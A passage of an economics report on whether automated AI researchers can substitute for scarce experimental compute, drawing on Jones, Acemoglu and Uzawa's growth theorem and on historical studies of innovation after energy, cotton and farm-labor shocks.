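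### Rigid recipes and a flexible menu

A second argument starts from individual techniques. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, treats each production technique as an idea suited to a particular mix of inputs. The technique works much less well with a different mix, so the elasticity of substitution is low in the short run. In the long run, producers can find techniques suited to the new mix.

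Each of the lab's three procedures uses labor and chip time in fixed proportions. Extra labor is useless without extra chip time, so the elasticity of substitution within a procedure is zero. The table shows what a lab with a fixed stock of a million chip-hours could do with each procedure.

| Recipe | Labor per study | Chip time per study | Studies from 1 million chip-hours | Total labor needed |
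|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs, little design | 10 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Fewer runs, more design | 30 hours | 500 hours | 2,000 | 60,000 hours |
| Few runs, careful design | 100 hours | 250 hours | 4,000 | 400,000 hours |

As the price of labor falls from $100 an hour to $1, the lab moves from the top recipe to the bottom one and uses 40 times as much labor per chip-hour, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. The exact figure depends on the starting and ending prices, because the lab switches recipes in jumps. The lab can thus substitute labor for compute fairly well even though no single recipe allows any substitution.

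But this menu allows at most 4,000 studies, so labor beyond 400,000 hours adds nothing. To run more studies, the lab has to discover new recipes. If it could always find one that halved the chip time per study but tripled the labor per study, every sixfold increase in total labor would double the number of studies. This is a Cobb–Douglas production function, the special case of the CES function in which σ is one and there is no ceiling. A thousandfold increase in labor would then raise the number of studies about 14-fold, and a millionfold increase about 210-fold.

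Jones's first model simply builds this in. In the notation used here, it is

Y = [α(K/K\*)^ρ + (1−α)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) · (K\*)^α · (A\*·L\*)^(1−α)

K\* and L\* are the amounts of compute and labor that suit the current technique, and A\* is its productivity. The term in brackets is a CES function with ρ below zero. When the actual inputs match the technique, that term equals one and only the Cobb–Douglas part remains. Suppose σ is 0.7 in the short run, α is 0.5, and labor grows a hundredfold. The pace of progress rises to 3.7 times its old level if the technique still suits the old mix, 7.6 times if it suits ten times as much labor, and 10 times if it suits the full hundredfold increase.

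Jones admits that assuming a long-run elasticity of exactly one is "somewhat arbitrary". He wants it mainly because of the theory of steady economic growth, and he then looks for a distribution of ideas that would produce it. Building on Hendrik Houthakker's work from the 1950s, he finds that a Pareto distribution does.

The derivation is short if the recipes are rigid. Say that a recipe yields a units of progress per hour of labor and b units per hour of chip time, so that the pace is whichever is smaller, aL or bK. Researchers find recipes at random. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that a new recipe has a labor productivity of at least a is proportional to a^(−k_L), which means that doubling the target always cuts the chance by the same fraction, however ambitious the target already was. The chance for compute is likewise proportional to b^(−k_K). If the two are independent, the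 chance of reaching both targets is the product, and after N discoveries the best recipes lie roughly along the curve

a^(k_L) · b^(k_K) = N

A lab picks the recipe that leaves neither input idle, so aL = bK = Y. Substituting a = Y/L and b = Y/K gives

Y = [N · L^(k_L) · K^(k_K)]^(1/(k_L + k_K))

The resulting production function is Cobb–Douglas. This depends on the Pareto distribution, which makes each further halving of compute equally hard to find. If recipes that need very little compute were rarer than a Pareto distribution implies, substitution would get harder as labor grew.

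The Cobb–Douglas result also requires the two productivities to be independent. Growiec (2006) allowed them to depend on each other and obtained a family of production functions that includes both Cobb–Douglas and the standard CES function. His later paper, *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change*, reports that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the Cobb–Douglas result. With rigid recipes, the elasticity falls below one if recipes that use compute well also tend to use labor well. Good recipes then cluster in the middle of the menu, and a lab that wants to trade a lot of labor for a little compute finds few good options. Such a correlation seems plausible for AI research. For example, the Olmo 3 team reduced the number of training runs by freezing its existing data mix, which presumably saved the researchers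 some work as well.

Even under Jones's assumptions, a lab has found only a finite number of recipes at any given time. One of them uses the least compute, and labor beyond what that recipe needs is wasted. Finding more recipes raises the limit on useful labor, but a lab that stopped looking would reach it.

### How long is the long run?

In Jones's framework, producers need time to find new techniques. He considers the putty-clay model an equally acceptable alternative. In that model, a firm can choose any ratio of labor to capital when it designs a machine, but it can't change the ratio once it has built the machine. The economy's overall ratio then changes only as old machines wear out. Casey (2017) combined this idea with directed technical change to explain American energy use. A single elasticity fits the long-run data on energy use but not the short-run data. He argues that the standard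 approach may therefore misjudge the effects of an energy tax.

Existing plans and software can limit substitution in AI research, as machines do in manufacturing. A team that has planned a series of training runs and written the software for them can't easily redo the plan for a lab with a hundred times as many researchers. But research projects usually last months and factories last decades, so by this reasoning labs should adjust much faster than manufacturers.

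The data Jones assembled suggest that the wider economy adjusts slowly. With an elasticity of one, capital's share of income would stay constant. Between 1960 and 1996, it rose from about 25% to more than 40% in American agriculture and fell from 41% to 22% in motor vehicles. Capital's share had a significant trend of at least a tenth of a percentage point a year in 22 of 35 industries. The long run may take longer than 36 years, or the elasticity for individual industries may not settle at one. Jones also mentions that workers' bargaining power or firms' markups may have changed, in which case the shares are weak evidence about the elasticity.

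### The long-run elasticity in Acemoglu's model

Acemoglu's 2002 model gives the long-run elasticity as a formula, which makes it possible to see what it would take to reach one. The previous section used the version without state dependence. A more general version includes it and measures its strength by δ, which runs from 0 to 1 in the cases considered here. A fixed number of scientists improve the two technologies at the rates

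growth per year in A_L = η_L · A_L^((1+δ)/2) · A_K^((1−δ)/2) · S_L

growth per year in A_K = η_K · A_L^((1−δ)/2) · A_K^((1+δ)/2) · S_K

S_L and S_K are the numbers of scientists working on labor and compute, and the η terms are constants. Growth here means the absolute increase. When δ is 0, existing knowledge of either kind helps both lines of research equally. When δ is 1, each line of research builds only on its own earlier work.

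With σ below one, abundant labor directs scientists toward compute. If δ is positive, their early results make later ones cheaper, and the shift goes further than it otherwise would. In the long run, A_K/A_L is proportional to (L/K)^((1−σ)/(1−δσ)). Acemoglu's lecture notes combine this with the formula for relative marginal products, and the result is

labor's relative marginal product ∝ (L/K)^((σ−2+δ)/(1−δσ))

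The elasticity of substitution is minus one divided by that exponent:

long-run σ = (1−δσ)/(2−σ−δ)

If σ is 0.7, the long-run elasticity is 0.77 when δ is 0 and 0.81 when δ is 0.5. It reaches one only when δ is 1, and the same holds for any starting σ below one. (Research can't lock in to a single input in the model when the inputs are complements.)

Turning an elasticity into a ceiling requires one more assumption, because better methods of every kind would raise the ceiling whatever happened to σ. To isolate substitution, suppose that the lab can only trade one kind of method for the other, along the curve

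A_K^(1−δ) + A_L^(1−δ) = constant

A lab that chooses the best point on this curve gets the same ratio of A_K to A_L as in Acemoglu's model. Caselli and Coleman (2006) used a menu of this shape to study how countries choose technologies suited to their workforces, and *A new class of production functions* connects their menu to Jones's random ideas. The table starts from equal weights, with today's labor, compute and both technologies set to 1.

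| State dependence δ | Long-run σ | Rise in A_K/A_L after 100× labor | Pace with 100× labor | Pace with 1,000,000× labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods fixed | 0.70 | none | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 0.77 | ×4.0 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | ×8.4 | 5.6 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | ×42 | 8.1 | 160 | 5,200 |
| 1 | 1.00 | ×100 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

The ceiling rises because a lab with unlimited labor gives up all its labor-augmenting methods for compute-augmenting ones. When δ is 0, this doubles A_K and raises the ceiling from 5 to 10. When δ is 0.5, it quadruples A_K and raises the ceiling to 20.

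At a hundred times today's labor, the change in methods adds fairly little unless δ is close to one. In the previous section, a fourfold rise in A_K raised the pace to about 12, compared with 4.8 in the table. That calculation left A_L unchanged, so it combined the shift shown here with a 2.5-fold improvement in all methods, which accounted for most of the gain.

The value of δ makes a large difference once labor has grown a millionfold, but nobody knows what it is for AI research, and Acemoglu remarks that it is hard to measure in practice. The ceiling disappears only in the very special case where δ is 1. The curve then becomes A_K · A_L = constant, the trade-off that Jones gets from independent Pareto draws with equal exponents. In his 2003 paper, Jones criticizes an older theory of growth for needing this same degree of state dependence, which he calls a "knife-edge case". His own route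 to an elasticity of one depends on a distribution that is arguably just as special.

A lab with a higher δ would have a higher long-run elasticity of substitution but would take longer to reach it. If A_K doubles every year while A_L stays constant, adjusting to a hundredfold rise in labor takes two years when δ is 0, about three when it is 0.5, and nearly seven when it is 1.

### Reorganizing research in days or weeks

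Forethought applies Jones's hypothesis to AI research. It argues that if millions of automated researchers arrived at a lab tomorrow, they would not speed up progress much at first, because compute would be a bottleneck. Once the lab had reorganized its research to use them well, ρ would be zero and the hard ceiling would be gone. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could complete this reorganization in days or weeks, in which case outside observers might only ever see the long-run elasticity.

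Forethought does not rely fully on this argument. Its preferred range for ρ still extends below zero, and it gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, AI software improves enough within a year to equal a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. The argument does seem to give a reason to take values of ρ very close to zero as seriously as the lower values economists usually estimate. The step from a higher long-run elasticity to an elasticity of one is much weaker, as Growiec and Acemoglu's formula show.

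The two-week timetable also requires that inventing methods depend much less on compute than other AI research does. Suppose again that δ is 0 and that at today's pace of research A_K would take two years to rise fourfold. A hundredfold increase in labor speeds up research 3.7 times before methods adjust, so the fourfold rise would take six or seven months. Even unlimited labor would only cut this to about five months, because the speedup cannot exceed 5 times. To finish in two weeks, the lab would have to develop methods about 50 times faster than today.

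Some methods of substituting research labor for compute could probably be adopted quickly. Closer checking of designs and runs, for instance, requires no invention, so automated researchers could introduce it quickly. Learning whether small experiments predict the results of large ones takes longer, because it requires running some large ones. Known methods that labor costs had ruled out could plausibly bring a quick gain, followed by a slower gain from new methods.

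Forethought also uses a thought experiment, which it credits to Ryan Greenblatt, to show that ρ can't be negative in the limit. With infinitely many AI researchers, a lab could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and would need no chips for experiments. This does refute the CES formula as a description of unlimited labor that uses no compute. But automated researchers run on chips themselves, so this method would waste compute. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for every token it writes, so it would use at least that many to do one multiplication that a chip could do directly.

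A more practical argument in the same note is that there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work. Small experiments might be enough, better software around existing models might help a lot, or models might generate useful training data for their successors. Each route has its own ρ, and labs will take the one where abundant labor helps most. This resembles Jones's menu of recipes, with whole research programs in place of single techniques.

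Cunningham and colleagues show why the best route may not stay the best. They consider an AI system whose efficiency depends on two algorithms, of which automated researchers can improve only one. If the system's total compute use is the sum of what the two algorithms use, and both start out using the same amount, then eliminating one algorithm's compute use can at most double overall efficiency. The result is a temporary burst of growth. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Software that already gets 50% of the theoretical performance out of a chip can be improved at most twofold. Labs could switch to another route whenever one ran out, and Forethought's argument would then still hold, but only as long as there were new routes that needed little compute.

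### Models that leave methods fixed

Two economic models of AI research from autumn 2026 treat substitution differently, but neither includes labs choosing methods to suit their mix of labor and compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a fixed elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The number comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. It determines how well tasks AI can do make up for tasks only humans can do, so it is not an estimate of substitution between labor and experimental compute.

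Using a long-run elasticity would barely change that model's conclusion. A software intelligence explosion requires two measures of returns to both exceed one. The return to wider capabilities is 3.45 in the main calibration and depends on σ. If Acemoglu's formula applied with δ at 0, σ would rise from 0.61 to 0.72 and this return to about 4.8. The return to efficiency is the tighter constraint, at 1.07, and doesn't depend on σ. In simulations across the range of published evidence, uncertainty about σ accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experimental compute, where a change in σ would matter most, and leaves the division of compute among uses to future research.

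Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute but don't specify how it combines with human and AI labor, because they think nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough. Testing their condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires only a local measurement of how much research productivity rises when AI models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. They calculate that the rise must be at least 15% per point and estimate that it has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, with signs that it is increasing.

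That approach can pick up a change in methods without modelling it, because the productivity gain will grow if labs learn to use abundant labor better. The measurement therefore depends on how long labs have had to adapt. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers. The answers will probably reflect the projects and software the teams have now. To learn about the long-run elasticity, we would have to ask how fast the teams could go after a year or two of redesigning their research around the extra people.

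## Theory: Uzawa's theorem and the input that cannot be accumulated

The models so far describe how methods respond to a single large rise in labor. In a software intelligence explosion, labor would keep rising for as long as software kept improving, while the stock of chips stayed the same. Economists have studied a similar imbalance in ordinary economies, where people can accumulate machines much faster than workers. In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa worked out what kind of technical change steady growth requires under this imbalance.

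### The theorem and its proof

An economy is on a balanced growth path when its output, consumption, capital and labor each grow at a constant rate. Uzawa's theorem rests on two assumptions. At any given date, doubling both capital and labor doubles output, and people add to the capital stock by saving part of that output. If such an economy is on a balanced growth path, it must be possible to write its output as

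Y = G(K, A·L)

where K is capital, L is labor, and A grows at the same rate as output per worker. In other words, all technical change must be equivalent to having more labor.

Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, were sure that Uzawa had proved the theorem but could not find a clear statement of it in his paper. Their version assumes that capital and labor earn constant shares of income. Schlicht (2006), in *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem*, found a much shorter proof that needs no assumption about income shares or saving behavior. Jones and Scrimgeour adopted it in *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem* (2008).

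The first step is to show that capital and output grow at the same rate. If capital wears out at the rate d and people consume C, then

growth rate of capital = Y/K − C/K − d

The left side is constant on a balanced path, so the difference between Y/K and C/K must be constant. Since Y, C and K all grow exponentially and people save something, this can happen only if both ratios are constant. Output and capital therefore grow at the same rate, g.

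The second step uses constant returns to scale. Output at date 0 is F(K₀, L₀), where F is the production function at that date. Multiplying both inputs by e^(gt) multiplies output by the same amount, which gives exactly the output of date t. Capital really has grown by that factor. Labor has grown only by e^(qt), where q is the growth rate of the workforce, so technical change has to supply the rest:

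Y at date t = F(K, e^((g−q)t)·L)

If output and capital grow by 3% a year and the workforce grows by 1%, technical change must have the same effect on output as adding about another 2% to the workforce each year.

Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, stress that the formula matches the true production function only along one growth path. The formula doesn't show what would happen if a country's capital suddenly doubled, or what people actually invented.

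There is a well-known exception when the elasticity of substitution σ is one. The production function is then Cobb–Douglas, and

(A_K·K)^α · (A_L·L)^(1−α) = K^α · (A_K^(α/(1−α))·A_L·L)^(1−α)

With α at one third, making capital 3% more productive each year has the same effect as making labor 1.5% more productive. Capital-augmenting change can continue indefinitely in this case, but we can always relabel it as labor-augmenting, so Jones and Scrimgeour don't count it as an exception.

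For any other σ the requirement is strict, and Schlicht calls steady growth "a highly singular and therefore highly improbable case". American data also seem to conflict with the theorem. Casey and Horii point out that equipment has been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods for at least half a century, which suggests capital-augmenting change, and that most estimates of σ between capital and labor are below one. They show that a third input can resolve the conflict, because capital-augmenting change is compatible with balanced growth if capital has an elasticity of substitution of one with at least one other input, possibly energy or land.

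### Acemoglu's account of the incentives

The theorem does not explain why inventors would supply the kind of change that balanced growth requires. *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2003) offers an answer, and *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem* (Irmen, 2013) sets out a simplified version. In that version, a fixed number of scientists invent tools for either capital or labor, and tools become obsolete at a constant rate. Each scientist raises the number of tools of one kind by a fixed percentage a year. Monopolists' total profits on capital tools are proportional to the income of capital, and their total profits on labor tools are proportional to the income of labor. Scientists are therefore drawn to the input that earns more.

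Suppose σ is below one and scientists spend some years making capital more productive. Saving already makes the capital stock grow, so effective capital now outgrows effective labor. Capital's share of income falls, and scientists move to tools that augment labor. In the long run, only enough scientists work on capital-augmenting tools to replace obsolete ones, and all lasting progress augments labor. Capital-augmenting progress occurs only in transition, for example after a shock raises capital's share, and it stops once the share returns to its long-run level.

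Irmen doubts that incentives explain the long-run pattern, and in the published version of *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem* (2016) he calls the usual finding "mainly an artifact of the underlying mathematical models". He extended Uzawa's theorem to economies that use some output for research or intermediate goods, and applied it to three models in which inventors can improve either input, including Acemoglu's. In each, constant returns and capital accumulation already rule out lasting capital-augmenting change, except in the Cobb–Douglas case.

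This seems right about where the economy ends up, but the theorem assumes that the economy is already on a balanced growth path. Acemoglu's incentives give a reason why it might get there. That reason is what matters for AI research, where nobody has grounds to assume balanced growth in advance.

### Fixed chips and growing labor

Casey and Horii note that the accumulating input in the proof can be anything people accumulate in proportion to saved output, not just machinery. Their example is labor in a preindustrial economy, where population rose with the food supply.

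Automated research labor could play the same role. As before, let n be the hours of research labor that a unit of inference compute yields. If a given research effort always adds the same amount to n, then

growth per year in n = θ · F(K, L), with L = n·K_inf

Here K is experimental compute, K_inf is inference compute, and θ is a constant. Both stocks of compute are fixed. Research raises n, which raises L, which produces more research.

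Suppose n grows at a constant rate g. The left side of the equation then grows at g, so research effort F must grow at g too. Labor also grows at g, but experimental compute doesn't grow at all. By the second step of Schlicht's proof, each unit of compute must do the work of e^(gt) units by time t. Balanced growth would therefore require compute-augmenting change as fast as the improvement in software.

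Irmen's paper has a similar result. If an economy stops adding to its capital, steady growth requires capital-augmenting technical change, which must also make up for capital that wears out. Likewise, a lab whose chips were failing would need to improve its methods faster than one whose chips lasted.

The difference can be large. Suppose σ is 0.7, α is 0.5, and n initially doubles in a year. If better methods also double the work done per chip-hour every year, n keeps doubling annually and reaches 16 times its initial level after four years. If work per chip-hour stays constant, the first four doublings take about 1.2, 1.8, 2.8 and 4.6 years, more than ten years in all. In this case, research approaches a ceiling of 5 times its original pace, so growth in n eventually becomes linear.

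Casey and Horii's version of the theorem covers any number of inputs, and each one that doesn't accumulate needs its own augmentation. Human researchers are such an input as long as there are tasks that only they can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI systems take over a growing share of these tasks, which has the same effect as adding humans to the tasks that remain. A lab could therefore overcome its compute shortage and still lack enough human judgement.

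### How far the analogy holds

The theorem gives a necessary condition for balanced growth but doesn't guarantee that anyone will meet it. If no one invents compute-augmenting methods, progress slows. When σ is below one, however, the incentives Acemoglu describes favor inventing them, because compute's share of research costs rises as labor accumulates.

Whether the incentives are strong enough for balanced growth depends on state dependence, δ. Balanced growth requires A_K/A_L to rise in proportion to L/K. In Acemoglu's 2002 formula, this happens only when δ is 1. The 2003 model assumes this value, since each scientist adds the same percentage however much others have already achieved. When δ is 0 and σ is 0.7, a hundredfold increase in labor raises A_K/A_L only fourfold, when balanced growth requires a hundredfold rise. Profit-seeking labs would then work on the right problem but make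 far too little progress on it to keep growth balanced.

An explosion is also not balanced growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three cases according to how much the yearly improvement in algorithms rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Growth slows toward zero if the rise is less than 1% and accelerates if it is more than 1%. Growth is steady only if the rise is exactly 1%, so Uzawa's theorem strictly applies only in that case.

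The need for compute-augmenting change still applies to an explosion. When σ is below one, research effort can never exceed α^(1/ρ)·A_K·K, so with K fixed, it can grow without limit only if A_K does. The alternative is the case that Whitfill and Wu consider implausible, in which human researchers alone would have caused an explosion.

In practice, hardware does grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips has more than doubled each year. If AI companies use their revenue to buy chips, compute becomes an accumulating input as well. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models an economy that invests in both AI workers and other capital. On the model's balanced path, both grow at the same rate, and output can grow steadily without technical change.

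*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how higher output can pay for more research and how each field's discoveries affect other fields. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loops. Treating hardware as fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation over a few months but a poor one over several years.

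More chips would not, however, make labor scarcer relative to compute. If a lab triples its chips and divides them as before, it can run three times as many experiments and automated researchers. The ceiling triples, but the ratio of labor to experimental compute still rises with n. The incentive to find compute-saving methods is therefore much the same whether hardware grows or stays fixed.

### Better algorithms can multiply experiments

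The most important difference from Uzawa's economy is that the same software improvement can make both inputs more productive. In the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson argues that the relevant input is the number of experiments, and that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on models of a given capability. On this view, neither input is fixed, whereas the bottleneck argument assumes that one essential input is.

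GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, shows the size of the effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match its accuracy in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A lab could therefore train about 700 such models with the compute that one needed in 2019. This figure doesn't measure how much experiments on such weak models can still teach researchers about the frontier.

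We can add Davidson's argument to the equation that Whitfill and Wu use. Suppose that whenever n rises by 1%, a unit of compute can do e% more experimental work. Then

growth per year in n = θ · n^φ · F(n^e·K, n·K_inf)^λ

The exponent φ measures how past advances affect the difficulty of new ones, and λ, which is at most one, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Whitfill and Wu's original equation has e = 0, so better algorithms increase only labor. When σ is below one, the equation produces an explosion only if φ exceeds one.

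If e is 1, both inputs grow in proportion to n. With constant returns, n factors out of the production function, and the right side becomes a constant times n^(φ+λ). An explosion occurs if φ + λ exceeds one, whatever the value of σ. Even if labor and compute are strong complements, neither becomes a bottleneck, because both grow at the same rate.

For values of e between 0 and 1, experiments increase more slowly than labor and eventually set the pace when σ is below one. The condition becomes φ + eλ > 1. Provided φ is below one, we can write this as

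λ/(1−φ) > 1/e

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the ratio on the left, the return to efficiency, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate is barely enough for an explosion if e is 1, but not if e is 0.9.

Some evidence suggests that e is well below one. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others finding that algorithms for pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If the compute needed for small experiments falls at the first rate and the compute needed for automated labor at the second, e is about 0.44. The return to efficiency would then have to exceed about 2.3, which is near the top of the interval. This calculation is rough because the compute needed to run automated researchers may fall at a different rate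 from the compute needed to train a model. Some improvements also affect only one input. For example, software that runs a trained model faster reduces the compute needed for research labor, but not for experiments that consist mainly of training.

If the experiments that matter grow along with the frontier, as sceptics hold, e could even be close to zero.

The extra experiments in Davidson's argument are a by-product of ordinary software progress, so they don't depend on labs responding to relative prices. The lower e is, the faster labor outgrows experiments, and the more an explosion depends on labs deliberately finding ways to get more from their compute.

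## Econometric studies: how innovation responded to input price shocks

Economists have tested Hicks's conjecture on episodes in which energy, cotton or farm labor suddenly became scarce. They typically compare technologies that depend heavily on the scarce input with technologies that don't, and count the patents, product designs or machines that appear afterwards. In most of these episodes, inventors responded to the shortage. The evidence is more mixed on how strongly they responded and how long they took, which we also need to know for AI research.

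### Energy prices, appliances and patents

Between 1973 and 1993, the US price of electricity rose 24% relative to the cost of appliance inputs, and the price of natural gas rose 69%. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, used Sears mail-order catalogs to study how appliance makers responded. They recorded the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, dating back to 1958.

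The catalogs helped Newell and colleagues distinguish whether manufacturers offered more efficient models because engineers had made efficiency cheaper or because buyers now wanted models that could have been built earlier. To do this, they estimated what it cost each year to build a model with a given capacity and energy use. Energy prices had no clear effect on how fast appliances got cheaper overall, but they did affect the direction of change in room air conditioners, where a 10% rise in the electricity price cut the extra cost of efficiency by about a tenth. The effect on central air conditioners was similar but less certain, and they found no effect on water heaters.

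The table breaks down the rise in the average efficiency of the models offered for sale, in percentage points. The parts don't sum to the total because the effects interact.

| Appliance | Rise in efficiency since 1973 | Due to energy prices | Due to government standards | Due to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 29.7 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| Central air conditioners (to 1988) | 58.9 | 16.1 | none in force | 36.8 |
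| Gas water heaters | 11.2 | 5.1 | 7.6 | −1.1 |

Prices account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. Most of that seems to have come from manufacturers choosing differently among designs they could already build. The estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the 8.2-point estimate for room air conditioners is 5.0, so the true effect could be zero.

Gas prices rose far more than electricity prices, yet water heaters improved least, probably because the technology made efficiency gains expensive. In 1975, making a water heater 10% more efficient raised its production cost by about 40%, compared with 4% for a room air conditioner. A strong incentive to save an input has little effect when the available ways of saving it are expensive. The same could be true of compute in some kinds of AI experiment.

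Manufacturers of room air conditioners hardly responded to electricity prices until about 1981, when labels showing energy use became compulsory. After that, a 1% rise in the electricity price raised average efficiency by about 0.87%. The labels may not explain all of this response, because central air conditioners had no labels in this period and their efficiency still rose by 0.73% for each 1% rise in price. But if visible costs do matter, an AI company that sets no internal price on experiments may be slow to economize on them.

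Patents measure invention more directly. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and measured each energy technology by its share of all successful domestic applications in a year. A later review, *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across 11 technologies. If energy prices doubled and stayed there, these technologies' share of patents would eventually rise by about 28%.

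The response builds up gradually. In Popp's model, each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the following year's, so half of the effect arrives within about 3.7 years and 90% within about 12, with an average lag of 4.9 years. (The review swaps the mean and median lags.) If inventors revised their price forecasts slowly, we would expect this pattern, so part of the lag may have been doubt about whether high prices would last.

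Patenting rose much faster in some fields than on average. Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The oil embargo began only in October 1973, so the increase from 1972 to 1973 probably had other causes as well.

Patenting in most of the energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early decline to diminishing returns. Later energy patents were less likely to attract citations, which suggests that inventors had used up the better ideas. A similar pattern in AI research would mean a burst of compute-saving methods soon after labor became cheap, followed by slower progress even if compute stayed as scarce.

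A broader study by Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar elasticity across industries in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, the number of environmental innovations was 3.4% higher. The effect grew with the lag between prices and innovation.

### A cotton shortage that favored the abundant input

In 1860, British mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the American South and 17% from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the US Navy blockaded the southern ports, and India's share of imports reached 74% in 1862. Indian cotton was dirtier than American cotton, and its small seeds clung to the fiber. Standard American gins, which remove the seeds, tended to cut up the fiber.

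Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used this shock to test Acemoglu's model. Three kinds of machinery mattered most for Indian cotton: machines that opened and beat the compressed fiber, devices that removed dirt during carding (the combing stage before spinning), and gins. Hanlon compared patents for these with patents for 19 other preparation and spinning technologies between 1855 and 1876. During the war, patents for the three kinds roughly tripled relative to the others. Their share of patents across all 22 categories rose from about 5% to more than 15% at the peak in 1863, and was back to 6% by 1867.

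Mills also wasted less cotton. Hanlon estimates that spinners lost about 22% of Indian cotton by weight in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866–68. This rough calculation attributes the whole rise in waste at the start of the war to the switch to Indian cotton.

In this case, inventors improved the input that had become abundant, as Acemoglu's model predicts when σ is above one. Two kinds of cotton can replace each other fairly easily. Hanlon cites an earlier estimate of 1.96 for σ, and his own imprecise estimates exceed 5.5. If labor and compute were as substitutable as the two cottons, abundant AI labor would lead labs to build better tools for AI researchers instead of reducing the compute that experiments need, though building those tools would still count as compute-saving change.

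The cotton data even show signs of strong equilibrium bias, in which an input becomes more valuable as it becomes more plentiful. The price of Indian cotton fell relative to American cotton at the start of the war, began to recover in October 1862, and stayed at or above its pre-war level for about a decade, even though its relative supply was much larger. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but they attracted little invention, and their relative prices stayed low for most of the period.

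The timing is awkward because the recovery began before gin patents peaked in 1863–64. Hanlon replies that inventors had already patented many carding and opening machines, and that merchants could store cotton for up to a year in anticipation of more inventions. He leaves open the possibility that mills also got better at handling Indian cotton through practice.

### Farm labor: buying machines and inventing them

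From 1942, Mexican workers known as braceros took seasonal jobs on American farms under agreements between the two governments. The United States ended the program on December 31, 1964, to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers. This shut out almost half a million braceros. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states by how heavily their farms had relied on braceros.

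The most exposed states lost about a third of their hired seasonal labor, yet farm wages and domestic employment there moved much as they did in states that had employed no braceros. Clemens and colleagues reject a wage increase as large as fixed methods and crops would imply. They find that farmers switched crops and adopted techniques that needed less labor. Hicks had listed both as ways to replace an expensive input without inventing anything.

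Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) describes older research by the economist Donald Wise on California's winter melons, for which no machine was readily available to replace stooping workers. Wise estimated that wages rose 67% and acreage fell 26%. In Michigan, the acreage of pickling cucumbers fell in 1965 and 1966 but grew again as farmers adopted mechanical harvesters. These single-crop estimates rest on less data than the comparison between states, but they fit the view that farmers could easily replace workers only when a suitable machine was available.

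San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, measured invention by searching the text of patents for the names of 16 crops, which yielded 2,563 American harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985. The share of foreign workers in seasonal labor ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. After 1964, patenting rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on foreign workers, relative to the others. The response began almost immediately and lasted more than 15 years. It was stronger for technologies for labor-intensive tasks, as we would expect if farmers wanted to save labor.

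The new machines only partly made up for the lost workers. San finds that, in states that had taken part in the program, farm values fell more in the more exposed counties, so farm owners ended up worse off than before. An AI lab could likewise find many ways to save compute and still progress more slowly than it would with more chips.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 is a second case of adoption. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar nearby counties that had stayed dry. Black farm workers left the flooded counties at once, and most did not come back. Over the following decades, landowners there modernized and came to use more machinery and other capital relative to labor than landowners in the dry counties. They bought equipment that manufacturers already sold, so the study provides evidence about the spread of known techniques but little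 about invention.

All three labor studies involve a loss of workers, whereas AI would make research labor plentiful. There is some evidence that plentiful labor has the opposite effect. San quotes Runsten and LeVeen, who argued in 1981 that cheap Mexican labor had allowed California's farms to postpone mechanization. San also suggests that if automation by AI makes labor abundant, it weakens the incentive to automate further. In AI research, the equivalent would be labs putting off developing labor-saving methods, which is not quite the same as developing compute-saving ones.

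### How long the responses took

The table puts the episodes side by side.

| Study | Shock | Response | Time to respond |
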